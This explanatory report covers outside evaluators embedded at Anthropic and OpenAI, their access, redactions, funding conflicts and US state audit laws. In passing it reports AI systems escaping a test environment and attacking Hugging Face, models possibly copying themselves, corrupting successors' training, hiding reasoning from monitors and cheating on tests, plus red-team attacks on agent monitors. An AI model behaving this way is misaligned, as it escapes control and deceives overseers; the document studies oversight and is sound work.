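An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, so nobody has to decide in advance which documents will matter. Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, after some of OpenAI's AI systems attacked another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the models had reportedly escaped from a test environment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that details of the attack shook the field and that public worry about catastrophic risks grew. METR published an investigation in August, and it records that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on September 30. Other AI agents had also gone beyond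 what people intended. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported afterward slowing their reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve safety.

Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer's staff may use a model for months before the public gets it, during which a misaligned model could set up an unauthorised copy of itself or try to corrupt the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An evaluator who receives only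 the finished model can't examine these procedures or what the model did during earlier internal use.

Apollo is right about the timing, but an embedded team might have missed the problem too. A handful of people can't watch every training run, and they may be studying something else when an agent misbehaves. Two three-week exercises inside AI companies provide better evidence for embedding. In March, a METR employee attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI. They found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it existed on and before July 21. OpenAI has since patched those that affected the working system, though METR hasn't verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving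 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Testing a finished model would not have revealed these flaws, because the monitoring is separate from the model.

A typical pre-release evaluation is much narrower, as in METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of remote access with the model's reasoning visible. METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic edited it, and METR approved the final text.

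### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei considered this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to providing this access without waiting for other companies.

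Gyges replied that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, questioning its independence and arguing that it lacks power because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. The bank comparison is indeed weak here, because a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their questions, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), they can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. The company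 can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

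### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

The first major result came on November 5, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the research behind new AI models. If each model helps build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards.

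The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29. Most of that period came before the October announcement, so the assessment is only a partial test of the new terms. The team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, measurements from training, and data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

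Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with results that someone can grade, and METR considers the link between these tasks and real-world ability uncertain. AP (2026) summarised the estimate as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's.

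Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main calculation, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about how to analyse the scores. Other reasonable assumptions, for instance about how difficulty varies between tasks, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

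Access to unreleased models mattered for this calculation. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace look more likely. METR could also date each model from the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it. An outsider who follows product launches sees the model later, or never if the company doesn't release it.

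METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed on the share. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

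### What readers cannot see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment without METR's agreement. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more the company gets from the same computing power), forecasts, and details of what might slow research down.

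That last omission affects one of the most alarming findings. As *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A reader who doubts this can't examine the bottlenecks METR considered. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes a summary harder to accept, because other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

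METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. But it was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These rights are an improvement on its exercise with several developers earlier in the year, in which companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this explicitly only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

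Anthropic retained some of that control over the scope of the work. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. This supports Gyges's objection about revocable authority, since verifying a promise to spend more on safety would require this kind of check. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

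### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its own models. In May 2026 it examined the section on automated research and development in the February report. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. It also objected that the report overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could automate that research fully.

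By August this objection had become much more pressing. Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, according to Benzinga (2026). It also reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they could no longer register improvements.

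METR also saw a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it did not show how close that guess was to two, which readers could not have known without the private version.

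METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A model can cross such a threshold while still posing low risk, since the threshold should give warning before the danger is high. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

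The November estimate doesn't show whether AI has doubled the speed of research. Suppose the pace of improvement has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. But researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, while Anthropic's August comparison was with no AI. If that earlier help had made them 10% faster, the factor compared with no AI would be 1.1 × 1.8, or about 2. Small changes in these rough inputs would put the factor above or below 2.

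On October 20, METR published a review of another section of the August report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR's review of automated research was part of the eleven-week assessment, which drew on internal data and interviews. METR's authorship alone is not a reason to give all its reviews the same weight.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's pledge on September 12 with a similar one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations. The company presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI developers and the US government.

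Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and examine whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will check:

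1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these measures.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if models can plan without leaving visible signs, finding no attempts in internal records is weak evidence that none occurred. Tests of the second claim are less reliable because a model might recognise them and behave differently. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including versions saved partway through training, along with training data, monitoring records and access to some researchers. An evaluator with only the finished model could partly test the second claim, but would have almost no evidence for judging the first and third.

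METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the subject, but METR will set its own priorities within it. Because the run is its largest, OpenAI can't have picked a minor one to make itself look good. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

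Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that is only for internal use. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027.

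Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to a check on OpenAI.

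### Redactions and conversations with staff

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them.

The rule on staff statements is more unusual. If an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against careless or mistaken remarks, but it also gives the company some control over what the public learns from its staff, especially about matters that leave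 no written record.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The restriction on internal-only models is awkward, because harm during development was a main reason for embedding evaluators. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, so it can act on those about unreleased models even though Transluce can't publish them. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

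| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff; Amodei promised ongoing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access to systems | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models and records for each assessment. Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides |
| Talking to staff | About 15 interviews for the November assessment | Apollo: approved staff. It must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who gets in touch |
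| Redaction | Anthropic can require it, and could remove any non-public information from the November assessment | OpenAI can request it. Apollo's terms rule out requests made simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What evaluators can say about the limits | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list its requests for access and OpenAI's decisions |
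| Unreleased models | METR's published trend includes them | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms appear to offer much deeper access, while OpenAI's include some useful protections for publication. This comparison is provisional because OpenAI's assessors have only just begun, whereas METR has already published a large assessment that shows how Anthropic uses its right to redact.

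### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said conversations with staff matter because they "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator who reads only the official safety documents may never learn that staff knew a test was broken.

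OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims.

The critics are right that the access falls short of what was promised. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the programme, because OpenAI chose to do it and the evaluators are credible. Limited access can also be enough to answer a specific question. METR may be able to say a good deal about one training run without reading anyone's messages, but with such access it would be much harder to show that OpenAI has no serious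 problem elsewhere.

### Should the evidence be public?

In a September essay written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" AI companies' safety claims because the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game the benchmark. Most of the companies' claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions.

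Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to behave less like accountants and more like scientists, who form hypotheses and look for evidence to test them. She also wants the investigators to publish as much of this evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying about what it saw, but they could form their own view of what it meant.

Cotra expects that publication could let developers learn from each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard to arrange privately for legal and social reasons. It could also let outside scientists, who stand to gain much less than company employees from moving fast, help set safety standards. And it would expose weak evaluators, because other experts could examine their reasoning. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't easily tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

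Cotra accepts that full openness isn't possible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but did not include the prompts or code it had used.

Companies keep information confidential for two main reasons. Anthropic says that some information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It said that it made its November redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

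These reasons are stronger for some subjects than for others. If METR finds a flaw in how a company monitors its agents, the company can fix it and then let METR publish the details, which would help other companies protect themselves. Evidence about faster research is harder to share, because a measurement that shows how Anthropic sped up its research may also show a competitor how to do the same. Someone who fears a race between developers has a reason to keep that information private, even if they have no interest in Anthropic's profits. But the company that wants secrecy also decides what to redact, and readers can't check whether a particular redaction protects the public or only Anthropic's lead.

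Someone other than Anthropic could read the full report without making it public. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Lawmakers with expert advisers could then judge whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. Outside scientists would still not get the evidence Cotra wants them to have, but Anthropic would no longer have the final say over who sees it.

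## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditors

A reader who can't see the evidence behind an audit has to trust the auditor. That is easier when the auditor has nothing to gain or lose from the result, but few organisations that assess frontier developers are in that position.

### The supply of auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while Apollo Research had 15 to 20 people. METR has about 35 people, according to Gyges.

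Money seems less scarce than people. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. That would pay for more than 100 audits at the lowest assurance level, which Brundage and colleagues roughly price at $300,000 to $600,000 each, but 35 people could carry out far fewer. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members knows.

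Commercial firms could fill some of the gap. Anthropic already uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Accounting firms, law firms and companies that test computer security could also take part. Security auditors know how to check a company's ordinary defences but have much less experience of protecting model weights. Academics have audited algorithms for years, often without inside access. In December 2025, a Princeton group helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations that now has twelve members.

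Hardly any organisation has all the necessary skills, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit.

### Payments and donations

AI assessors generally get their funding from a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. A fee that does not depend on the auditor's findings removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be.

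METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it accepts free use of their models. Gyges values this use at millions of dollars and describes it as the main product these companies sell. A thief who obtained METR's key in March used about $600,000 of donated credits in three weeks. With $71 million in commitments, METR could perhaps pay for some of its model use itself.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Anthropic employees gave 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6%, all in unconditional donations. The companies themselves gave nothing, and by November 2026 Transluce had done no paid evaluations, though its policy permits them. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A group of individual donors can't withdraw its support as easily as a single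 client can, but donors who work at Anthropic probably own shares in it. Transluce bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and it discloses relevant donations alongside its results.

Gyges also traces funding through intermediaries. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits there is no proof.

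*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds similar links across the AI Evaluator Forum's members and asks how the public would react if investors in BP and Shell financed the oil industry's inspectors. The comparison raises a fair question about public trust, but it is less helpful for predicting bias, because people who fund AI safety work may want evaluators to find problems even if they own shares in a developer.

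### The next invitation

An auditor that takes no money from a company still needs permission to examine the company's next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may discourage assessors from publishing findings that could lead the company to deny them access.

Companies have also had formal power over publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's June summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The published summary still included METR's finding that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), the company removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

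Both companies therefore let some criticism through. A reader still can't tell whether an evaluator left something out of the draft because it expected the company to object.

### Friends and former colleagues

METR disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

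People also move between the companies and their evaluators. An Anthropic employee recently left for METR, for example. AI companies and safety officials say the field has always been small and people from frontier developers make good evaluators. Someone who has trained a large model will know where to look for problems, but may also hesitate to criticise former colleagues or hope to work with them again.

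The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to address such conflicts in AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. One item on its checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this item misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. During METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR truthfully answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment and disclosed the talks.

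AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts of interest, which arguably covers talks about a job. A specific question about such talks would be harder to overlook, and other fields have long asked one. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission.

An assessor's ties to a developer's competitor can also create a conflict of interest. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, took investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. If American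 and Chinese developers reviewed each other's models, as Elon Musk has suggested, every review would have this conflict.

### Sharing an office

Embedding auditors in a company also threatens their independence, but more slowly. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and join Friday staff drinks "really become part of the company", and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

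But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can't get anything done. An auditor who stays away to remain impartial may learn too little to judge the company. Rotating the embedded staff would help, though an organisation of 35 people has few replacements to send.

METR's criticisms of Anthropic in November are a good sign, but its staff had been working there with employee-like access for only a few weeks. A test of their independence after a year or two would be more informative.

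### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Gyges concluded in September that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges argues that even a fully independent METR would be too small to keep track of a company with thousands of employees, and would lack authority. A bank supervisor works for the government and can start proceedings that send bankers to prison, while METR can only publish what it finds and risk losing its access. Gyges also argues that Anthropic could have given an auditor legally enforceable powers but chose not to.

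Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest test, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down the full details of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

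The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap compared with $71 million and would reduce some of the suspicion. No disclosure rule would resolve the objection about authority. METR can warn the public about Anthropic, and has already criticised the company's evidence in its reviews, but it can't make Anthropic act on a warning.

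### The lesson of Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved them while also earning large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and punish bad practice.

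Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to adopt several rules from finance, including a strict separation between auditing and consulting. But they say financial auditors were still "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis because they competed for contracts from the companies they examined. The oversight board that inspects auditors had existed for several years by then, so inspections don't remove the incentive created by letting companies choose and pay their auditors.

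Some financial rules don't fit a small industry. If an auditor's only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees, each would provide about 17% of its revenue, which would break a 15% limit on revenue from any one client. A large accounting firm would meet the limit easily because it has thousands of clients. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

The larger difference is that accountants have agreed rules for what counts as revenue or debt. An inspector can apply the same rules to an auditor's file and decide whether the auditor should have approved the figure. AI has no accepted criteria of this kind, which is one reason Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims.

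An oversight board for AI auditors could check whether they disclosed their conflicts of interest, kept proper records and ran the tests they reported, but it would struggle to judge whether a competent auditor should have called the model safe.

### What the evaluators ask for

On September 18, six days after Amodei proposed embedding evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out terms that would make such work credible. More than 100 people signed the open letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations. It contains five conditions:

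1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. The companies may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
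4. Companies may not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The ban on other significant business would exclude a consultancy that also earns large sums helping clients use the developer's products. The allowance for intellectual property is looser, since a company could call much of what it knows about training a trade secret. The letter also doesn't specifically restrict donations from a developer's employees or investors, the ties that worry Bak-Coleman most.

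### Changing who pays

Secure funding is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet while evaluators rely on donors and developers. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence about how well they work:

- An insurer could pay for the audit. It would want an accurate answer because it loses money when it underestimates a risk. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little financial reason to investigate a disaster that would cost far more. Insurers and governments also haven't settled which AI risks ordinary policies cover.
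- A regulator could collect money in a common pool and pay auditors from it. If the regulator also chose the auditor, a company couldn't replace one it disliked. Auditors might then have to worry about pleasing the government.
- The industry could pay a levy to an independent body. To take an invented figure, 0.1% of $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year, enough for up to 50 audits at the second assurance level.
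- Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay. They need to know whether the product is reliable, but they may care less about what a developer does with models it never sells.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026. Developers instead agreed with the White House to hire auditors themselves.

### Rules for auditors, and someone to enforce them

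A cooling-off period would make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. OpenAI includes such periods in the protocols for its embedded assessments. A long wait would reduce the number of people available in a field with so few experts, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work for an audit without leading it. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company. Former employees may struggle to comply quickly, because shares in a private company are difficult to sell.

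Accreditation would help buyers and governments recognise competent auditors, and California's auditor registry may do the same. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities. But until the field agrees on what good auditing involves, accreditors may reward organisations that resemble existing auditors and keep out newcomers with better methods.

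Some testers also need legal protection. A criminal might split a dangerous request across several accounts so that each part looks harmless. A researcher who wants to find out whether a company would notice has to do the same without special treatment, which can break the company's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to protect researchers who do this in good faith, provided they follow established practice. Without that condition, the protection could leave nobody liable for a careless test that caused harm.

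One proposal for enforcing the rules is a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the financial oversight board. It would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Standard contracts would support its work by making it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

Even honest auditors can achieve little if the law gives them the wrong task. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which sets out eight conditions for good policy, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

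## Laws and agreements that call for outside audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. California and New York regulate the same companies without requiring an audit. The European Union has a binding law and a voluntary code that calls for outside evaluation. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

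### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6. According to the Daily Herald, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its strictest duties on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious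 crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to hire one. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that contains the framework duty. That section also requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new model and to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them.

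Under Illinois SB 315, the auditor mainly verifies that a company follows its own rules. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, presents the audit as a shift from disclosure to independent verification. Suppose a company's framework classes a model as dangerous if it doubles a novice's chance of completing a weapons-related task. The auditor can check that the company ran the study and acted on the result. Because the law lets developers choose their thresholds, the auditor could still report full compliance if the company had set the threshold at a tenfold increase.

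The ban on false statements gives the auditor one way to examine the risk itself. If a company announces that its model gives novices no material help, but its own tests suggest otherwise, the auditor can report a violation. The ban doesn't apply to statements the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company may require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The act doesn't expressly give auditors a right to test a model or interview staff. An auditor who saw only documents would not meet even Brundage and colleagues' lowest assurance level.

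Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for this kind of work.

The auditor's report must describe the company's internal controls, the audit's methods, any material departures from the rules and any conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy. The company must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the redacted information.

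An unfavorable audit report doesn't stop the company from releasing a model. The state attorney general can sue a company that skips the audit, doesn't publish the report or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million fine is 0.006% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so the embarrassment of a critical report may matter more.

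### California and New York: publish and report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both use the same computing power and revenue thresholds as Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new model. Large developers must also publish a framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but neither state requires them to hire any.

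An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that neither state kept its audit requirements.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation in all three states, and $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois.

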